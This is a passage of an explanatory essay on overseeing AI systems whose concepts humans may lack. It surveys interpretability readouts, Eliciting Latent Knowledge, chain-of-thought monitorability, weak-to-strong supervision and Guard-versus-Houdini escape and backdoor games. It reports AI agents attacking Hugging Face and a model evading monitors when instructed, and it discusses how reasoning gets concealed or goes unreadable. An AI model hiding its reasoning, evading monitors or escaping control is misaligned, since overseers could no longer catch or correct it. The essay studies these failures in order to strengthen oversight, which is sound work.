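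Her variable Λ has to meet two conditions. The first, mediation, is that Λ accounts for everything that connects two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂. Once its value is known, they are independent:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

The other condition, redundancy, is that each observation is enough to determine Λ on its own:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A variable that meets both is a natural latent.

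Suppose a factory fills each jar with either all red or all blue marbles, with equal probability, and makes each marble large or small at random. Alice takes two marbles from a jar. The chance that both are red is ½, rather than the ¼ it would be if their colours were independent. But if she already knows that the jar's marbles are red, she learns nothing about one marble by looking at the other, because she knows both colours and the sizes are unrelated. The colour of the jar's marbles therefore satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, since she can learn it from either marble alone.

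Bob explains the marbles by batch number rather than by jar colour. Odd batches happen to be red and even ones blue, so anyone who knows Bob's number can work out Alice's colour. Under the theorem, the same is true of any variable Bob might use, provided it also satisfies mediation, meaning that the two marbles are independent given its value. Each marble determines the jar's colour, and the two always indicate the same one. Two independent marbles can be certain to match in this way only if just one colour is possible given Bob's variable, so his variable must determine the colour.

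Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could use the first observation, *X*₁, as his variable, because once he knows *X*₁, he can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Alice's variable must then follow from *X*₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The bias of a bent coin fails this test if each observation is a single toss. The bias explains why the tosses tend to agree, but one toss is not enough to determine it. With a thousand tosses in each observation, one could estimate the bias closely, and a version of the theorem allows for small errors. Temperature is a more useful example. The temperature of a whole gas at equilibrium can be determined from any sizeable part of it, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part provide no information about those of another.

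The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob's batch number determines Alice's colour, but Alice cannot infer from "red" whether the batch was number 3 or 7. If humans are Alice and the machine is Bob, the theorem implies that the machine has the information behind some human concepts, but does not settle what else it has. People could be sure of having the information behind a machine's concept only if that concept were a natural latent.

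Even then, they could have the information without understanding it. A number's digits fully determine whether it is prime, but the girl who followed the table of rules knew the digits and had no idea what a prime was. The theorem also assumes that both sides make the same predictions. That assumption fails for systems such as AlphaZero, which people would most like to learn from because they predict better than people do.

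Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already divide up the world much as adults do. Neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and engineers can sometimes graft part of one network onto another.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Pierucci and colleagues report a challenge from Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who adjusted the similarity measures to account for model size. After this correction, the evidence that models agree on the overall arrangement of items was much weaker, but the models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours. Two models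 might both place "violin" next to "cello", for example, but disagree about how far either is from "volcano". Gröger, Wen and Brbić called their alternative the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Whichever hypothesis is right, models that agree with each other could still share a distinction that no human has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that larger models will eliminate such differences, arguing that models became more like people as they approached human performance and will become less like them as they exceed it. That is plausible, but the puzzle with the bishop suggests that better performance need not require new concepts.

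### Reading out a model's thoughts in English

Other researchers try to translate a model's internal states directly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets them a challenge for future work called thought logging, which means keeping a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. An entry might be "Goal: win the game" or "80 per cent confident that the king is exposed". Even an incomplete log would be useful, but people could read only the entries whose content they had words for. A concept that humans lack might appear as a placeholder, leaving the reader in the same position as the town clerk who wrote "The bridge is flurg" in his notebook.

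In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that starts from the words a model might go on to produce. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output changes relative to a small change in each input. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score for the word "Paris" by 0.03, the entry is 3. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee's group used this idea to find patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. They call the set of these patterns J-space, which makes up only part of the model's internal activity.

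Material outside J-space is not necessarily alien. It may include familiar material that is not about to influence what the model says, much as a person talking about the weather still knows her own address. A pattern inside J-space may also influence an ordinary word without having the same content as that word, as the example of "lack" and brevity shows.

Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, produce whole descriptions. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), they have a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a passage of English, and a reconstructor, which turns the passage back into an activation. Developers train both together so that the passage keeps the information needed to rebuild the original activation.

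The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. Suppose an activation were a single number with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four occasions. The squared distances from the average, 4, add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the reconstructor gives 2, 2, 6 and 6, each value is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4 and the fraction explained is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.

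A real system described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also scored about 0.8. This version received activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text and had to reconstruct the last one. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64. Much of the system's score could therefore come from repeating what the model had just read, from which people would learn little about how the model interpreted it. So the score does not show that English can capture four-fifths of what goes on in the model at that point. The researchers did not think the quoting was a major problem yet, because the system still did about as well as the standard version on their other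 tests.

A description can also be accurate enough to identify a state and still make false claims about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. When a monitoring model compared the true account of an activation with accounts of other activations, the true one won all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims in them, the true account won only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

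*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives an example in which the error would matter. A verbalizer might describe a state as the model's belief that it is being tested. But the state might only represent that the prompt looks artificial or is laid out like a test. These features occurred together in the experiments that supported the description, so all three explanations predicted the same results.

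The autoencoder's design also makes alien concepts harder to find. Developers penalise the verbalizer for departing from ordinary English, because the autoencoder's two parts could otherwise develop a private code that people could not read. But the penalty also pushes the verbalizer to describe any state in familiar terms, whether or not they fit. The other readout described in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation, so some phrase will always come top, even if none is right.

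It is more promising to look at what the descriptions leave out. Researchers could replace an activation with its reconstruction and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the description left out something that mattered. This might be the exact wording of the text, a number that the verbalizer rounded, or several familiar details that did not fit. The researchers could add these to the description one at a time and repeat the test. If the difference persisted after they had added everything they could think of, they would have found a pattern that affects behaviour but that they could not describe. They could then name it and start collecting examples.

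## Overseeing AI systems whose reasoning exceeds human grasp

Oversight is human supervision of an AI system, meant to detect and correct unwanted behaviour. People already oversee systems whose reasoning they cannot fully follow, although nobody has yet shown that an AI system uses a concept humans lack. An overseer may miss something important, and so approve something she should have stopped, because the reasoning is too long, because it uses a concept she lacks, or because the system conceals it. These problems have different remedies.

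### Length, missing concepts and concealment

Suppose a town uses an AI system to inspect its bridges, and an engineer has to approve the reports. One report is 10,000 pages long, and on page 6,212 the system has confused two kinds of bolt. She would recognise the mistake at once if she ever reached that page. In another report, only one page long, the system declares a bridge safe because it is not flurg. A third is short and uses only ordinary words, but leaves out a crack the system detected.

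Length is a practical limit. Colleagues can divide the pages between them, software can check any formal proofs, and in a debate a rival system can point to the page with the mistake. These methods don't help much when the engineer doesn't understand a word, such as "flurg". A rival can draw her attention to the word, but she still can't tell whether the bridge is flurg. She needs lessons, a substitute phrase she understands, or a way to test the conclusion without the word, such as driving loaded lorries over the bridge.

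Lessons would not help an overseer find a crack that the system has concealed, because she already knows what a crack is. She needs information that the system does not control, such as the results of her own inspection or a reading of the system's internal state. Developers can also avoid training methods that reward a system for leaving things out.

The engineer can easily mistake an evasive report for a profound one, and she may then ask the system to explain its concepts when she should be looking at the bridge. If an overseer often approves words she doesn't understand, a system can also hide things more easily by describing them in such words.

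### Where an overseer needs a concept

An overseer has to define a harm before she can look for it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that current monitoring relies on categories people can specify, such as deception, manipulation and power-seeking. But a definition can describe an effect without describing its cause. In Cappelen and Dever's example of falling lifespans, people have no concept of what is killing them, but they know what dying young is, so they could tell a monitor to flag anything that shortens lives. However, unless somebody can predict the deaths, they may have to happen before the monitor can flag the cause.

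The engineer also has to recognise evidence of the harm. If a report describes a bridge as "flurg" and nobody has told her that flurg bridges collapse, she cannot use the report as a warning.

A good result can come from bad reasoning. Anyone can see whether a bridge is still standing without understanding the concepts used to design it, but if the reasoning behind the design was bad, it may fail at the next bridge. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the right answer helps a monitor check an argument. Three AI models each wrote numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions, 237 solutions in all, and physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each. In 24 solutions, the final answer was correct despite an error in the reasoning.

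Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions, then judged whether each solution contained an error. The researchers scored them by averaging the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it. When they had the correct answer, they flagged about 30 percentage points more of the solutions that reached a wrong answer, but they were no better at finding errors in solutions that reached the right one.

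The researchers then gave seven of the monitors a wrong answer and told them it was correct. When this answer matched the conclusion of a flawed solution, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. When it contradicted the conclusion of a sound solution, they flagged 58 points more of these solutions. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. They seem to have often compared conclusions first and found fault with the reasoning afterwards.

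The result for correct answers with faulty reasoning is based on only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of them. The errors were also unintentional and involved familiar physics. An overseer who lacked a concept used in the argument would presumably be even more tempted to judge it by its conclusion.

### The guarded diamond

Sometimes the overseer cannot judge even the result. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a hypothetical case in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video people will like.

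Suppose one plan allows a thief to take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video looks perfect, so people approve the plan. But the predictor had to take the photograph into account to predict the video, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its network.

People could train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", using cases where they were sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator would report what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator would work out what a person would believe after watching the video and report that.

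| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and the reporters agree on them. The reporters disagree about the photograph, but people who don't know about it will either leave that case out of the training data or label it "yes". If they label it "yes", training will favour the human simulator.

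Better equipment solves only part of the problem. With scales under the diamond, people could label the photograph case correctly, and a reporter that simulated someone with only a camera would get it wrong. But a reporter that simulated someone with a camera and scales would get it right, and would still be wrong about any trick that neither instrument detected.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the direct translator, such as preferring the simpler reporter, and looked for a possible case in which each would fail. If the predictor represents diamonds much as people do, reading off the answer should be simpler than simulating a person. But if nothing in its model of the vault corresponds to a diamond, translating could be more complicated than simulating a person, and a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong reporter. A difference in concepts can therefore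 prevent people from getting a true answer to a question in plain English.

The human simulator need not intend to deceive. It does what its training rewarded, and the overseer still misses the theft. Even a perfect direct translator would answer only the questions people asked, so if the predictor registered that the diamond was about to become flurg, nobody would think to ask about it.

In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none of them solved the problem in general. Later that year Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without human answers. They searched a language model's activations for a measure *p* that treats a statement and its denial as truth does:

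*p*(statement) + *p*(denial) = 1.

On average, this method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. But many properties other than truth satisfy the equation. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that when a text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could detect her opinion instead of the truth. This is the same problem as the human simulator. A person who believes a statement normally disbelieves its denial, so human beliefs usually satisfy the equation too.

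Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues reported more encouraging results the same year. They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. A simple classifier that read the models' activations closed 89 per cent of the gap between their untruthful and truthful performance, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

They also tried another approach, which in the diamond example would mean checking whether the predictor expects a normal video for the normal reason. Usually the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. If it shows one for some other reason, the predictor's activations may look unusual. In their experiments, an untruthful answer picked at random looked more unusual than a truthful one 95 per cent of the time. This approach is useful to overseers who lack the concepts to understand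 that other reason, because they can still notice that something is odd. But harmless novelties will also look odd, and the method relies on the cases it treats as normal being free of tampering. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, because they had planted the mistakes themselves.

### What overseers learn from written reasoning

Developers also rely on a simpler source of information. Leading AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Another model usually reads it and alerts people to anything suspicious. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this to work:

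1. The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the language it uses.
3. The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
5. The monitor catches more than it would from the model's actions alone.

This kind of monitoring has practical value. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, such monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

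Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it writes. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it gave Astra such instructions. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It also found that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol.

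OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes tests in which nobody told the model to hide anything. A monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions and final answers, or all of these, and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor learned less about Astra than about Sol from the reasoning alone, at most text lengths, but more from the actions and final answers alone.

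OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed, but it remained in a few tests. For example, changing the information in some health questions shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of the change.

Astra often just wrote too little. Excessive length and unfamiliar concepts do not explain most of this decline, and Astra may not have been concealing anything. Overseers could get developers to train models to write more, or they could rely more on what the models do.

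Other developers report similar trends. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible. They also report that Anthropic has raised concerns about its own most powerful models. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same network layers several times so it can reason more before it writes a word. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

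Some research models already reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but people may still be able to learn something from those numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee on a model with a planted fault. Ramjee could detect misaligned reasoning by examining the model's internal states, even when its output looked harmless.

### Text that people cannot read

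A text can be unreadable even when its content is ordinary. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes BabelTele, a way of rewriting text for AI models that deliberately gives up human readability. The researchers compared how well people and Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer questions about the rewritten texts, and concluded that for people BabelTele is no longer natural language in the usual sense. But BabelTele is more like shorthand than like "flurg", because each text began as normal prose and a reader who was stuck could go back to the original.

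The same may be true of the strange wording that models sometimes develop on their own. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' reasoning. If these interpretations are accurate, readers could understand the translated reasoning with concepts they already had, though they still have to trust the translator.

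Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish a readability score for a model's written reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores, after researchers had checked its judgement against human ratings. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used a scale of this kind and found that training a model only to make its written reasoning reflect how it reached its answers raised its readability score by an average of 1.5 points.

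Testing whether a reader can use a model's reasoning comes closer to measuring understanding than asking whether the reader finds it clear. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gave models the beginning of a solution to a maths problem, without the problem, and asked them to predict the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) asked a weaker model to continue a stronger one's unfinished reasoning. However, the readers in both tests were AI models, and a text that helps a weaker model may not help a person.

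Even a readable solution may not show which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures the importance of each step by its "advantage", the reinforcement learning term for how much an action improves the expected result. If a model would reach the right answer 60 per cent of the time before a step and 80 per cent after it, the step's advantage is 20 percentage points. The researchers could identify the important steps from the text fairly well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. Overseers may therefore understand every sentence of a successful solution and still not know which steps made it succeed.

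### Experiments with weaker supervisors

To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, researchers can use a weaker AI model, or a person without specialist knowledge, as the supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports an early study in which people discussed difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

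In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI removed people from the experiment. They trained a strong model on answers from a weak one, mistakes included. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the idea, the question was whether the strong model could exceed its weak supervisor. Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, the strong model trained on its answers 70 per cent, and the same strong model trained on correct answers 80 per cent. The share of the gap that the strong model recovers is then

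(70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = ½.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers. Simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

A strong model can exceed its supervisor because it already has much of the knowledge it needs, and the supervisor's answers mainly show it which task to do. But it could instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, as the human simulator does with the diamond. OpenAI could tell which had happened because it had the correct answers, which overseers of a more capable system might not have.

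Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied supervision of systems that resist it. They set up games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. In the social game Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy. In Debate, a judge hears two AI debaters and has to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program that the Guard then inspects. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

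The researchers gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, using the same formula as chess ratings. They then estimated how these ratings rise with general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. For a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability, they estimated the following chances of successful oversight:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
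| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both improve at the same rate. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger, the Guard wins half the time. With two stages of 200 points each, the Guard keeps a 200-point advantage in each stage. It has about a 76 per cent chance of winning each stage and a 58 per cent chance of winning both (0.76 × 0.76). With four stages of 100 points each, its chance of winning each rises to about 85 per cent, but its chance of winning all four is only about 52 per cent, because every stage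 is another opportunity to fail.

The games differed in which player gained most from greater ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gained more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues warn that their games are much simpler than real oversight, and that their models acted as opponents only because they were prompted to. The percentages also come from lines fitted to single games, since nobody ran the stages one after another. For the present question, the games are limited because they test whether a supervisor can overcome concealment, and none was designed around a concept the supervisor lacked. A Guard that missed a backdoor, for example, could have understood it if someone had pointed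 it out.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites this research and takes a complementary approach, seeking formal guarantees about an AI system in use. It draws on conformal methods, which use past cases to set a cut-off. In a simple version, an overseer who wanted to miss no more than about 5 per cent of dangerous actions would score known dangerous actions by how suspicious they look, then set the cut-off so that 95 per cent of them would trigger an alarm. Such guarantees normally hold only if new cases resemble the old ones, and a new kind of harm may not resemble them.

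### Convincing explanations

An overseer who doesn't follow a system's reasoning can ask it to explain. Her feeling that she then understands is some evidence that she does, but only if it would be harder for the system to convince her of something false than of something true.

Suppose an overseer thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the AI system can convince her of 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, then being convinced should raise her confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If it can convince her of 90 per cent of each, being convinced is not evidence that the claim is true, and her confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

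In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about the second case. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This does not show that the systems can persuade people of falsehoods as easily as truths, and a person can give to charity for good reasons. But people can change their minds or donate without understanding anything new. The more persuasive a system is in general, the less an overseer can infer from being persuaded by it.

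The engineer can instead test her understanding by using the system's explanation of "flurg" to classify ten bridges she has not seen, then comparing her answers with the system's. The chess grandmasters took a similar test when they had to solve new puzzles without help after studying AlphaZero's solutions. If the engineer's answers agree with the system's, she has learned something about how it uses the word. She still needs a separate test, such as putting a heavy lorry on a flurg bridge, to find out whether such bridges are dangerous.

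Park proposes that AI systems state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check, along with a proof or certificate. An eloquent explanation would then count for little without a valid argument. Park accepts that a valid proof can still start from false premises or serve the wrong objective. Someone who understands the subject would still have to check for these errors.

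### Whether checkable outcomes are enough

One could conclude that overseers need to understand only outcomes and checkable claims. Patients who can't follow a drug's chemistry still take it because trials have shown that it works. The town clerk could close the bridge without knowing what "flurg" meant, and the arithmetician could accept Goldbach's conjecture from a proof about sets she had no concept of. If a harm matters to people, it should eventually affect something they understand, such as their health, money or freedom. An overseer could watch those things and refuse any plan whose important effects she couldn't check.

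The objection is that people can check only for what they can describe. Pierucci and colleagues warn that the categories people use to define a risk may capture only part of what goes on inside a model. If a harm fits none of those categories, no evaluation will test for it and no monitor will be told to report it.

Nagel's nine-year-olds help separate two versions of this objection. Suppose they hire an adult to manage their savings, and he puts everything into an investment that inflation will make worthless in 30 years. They have no concept of inflation. Each year they count the money, find none missing, and approve his work. They can conceive of the eventual harm, since they know what it is to be unable to buy food, but they cannot conceive of its cause, so they will discover the harm too late. Checking outcomes has the same weakness against any harm that is slow or irreversible, even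 if everybody could recognise the outcome.

There might also be harms that people could not conceive of. Perhaps the adult is depriving the nine-year-olds of something valuable that they will never miss. Checking outcomes would not reveal this, because the children would never classify the outcome as bad. It is hard to say how likely such harms are for human beings, since nobody could give an example. But the objection is correct about them, because people cannot test for a harm if they have no concept of it and it affects nothing else they care about.

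Some precautions, however, do not require testing for a particular harm. Even without the concept of inflation, the nine-year-olds could forbid the adult to sign anything they could not cancel, let him manage only a tenth of their savings, and hire a second adult to review his decisions. Overseers of AI systems can likewise limit what a system may do, prefer actions they can reverse, and stop it when its internal activity looks unusual. These limits will also rule out some good plans, since an overseer who lacks the relevant concept cannot tell a harmful plan from a beneficial one. Overseers may also struggle to recognise which actions are reversible if the effects are as unfamiliar as the reasoning.

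### Understanding as part of a safety decision

The person who decides whether an AI system is safe enough to release often relies on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now that companies work under time pressure and can generate documents with AI, it may no longer show this. They propose requiring decision-makers to justify the claim that their understanding is sufficient.

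A decision-maker would make this claim in a personal statement. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the purpose of the decision and the consequences of a mistake, and why this is the right decision to be making. She would have to show that she can reason about each subject, explain it, challenge it, revise it, and predict how the case would change if the facts changed. For example, she might have to find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI system, or defend the safety case without automated help.

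She does not have to understand everything herself. Barrett and colleagues distinguish direct grasp, where she can reconstruct and defend part of the case, from warranted deference, where she knows what role that part plays and has good grounds to trust the people who produced it. The statement has to record which she is relying on.

She also keeps a list of what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. For example, if she doesn't know how a test works but needs only its result, she can note the gap and move on. If her decision depends on something she only partly understands, she has to learn more, justify deferring to someone else, or not go ahead.

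Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wanted to use an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Over 12 weeks, a small team played the roles of experts and decision-makers. They found objections to the original plan that they could not answer, so they redesigned the system and replaced the decision to deploy it with one about whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, although they had worked on the case themselves. The team designed the tests of understanding but did not give them to anyone, so it is unclear whether passing them would show that a decision-maker understood enough.

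Even with better tests, the register could list only the gaps that somebody has noticed. The clerk could enter "flurg" because he had heard the word, but the nine-year-olds would have had no reason to enter "inflation". Judging whether a decision depends on a concept can also require understanding that concept. The engineer might record that she needs only the result of the flurg test, unaware that anything flurg also poisons the river.

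Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who defers to a head of technology, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could show that this chain is trustworthy. If the engineers understand the evidence, they can at least answer questions about it. But if they rely on the AI system's account of itself, everyone in the chain is trusting the system they are supposed to oversee. Under the proposal's rules, the company should not go ahead if the decision depends on that account and nobody has independent grounds to trust it.
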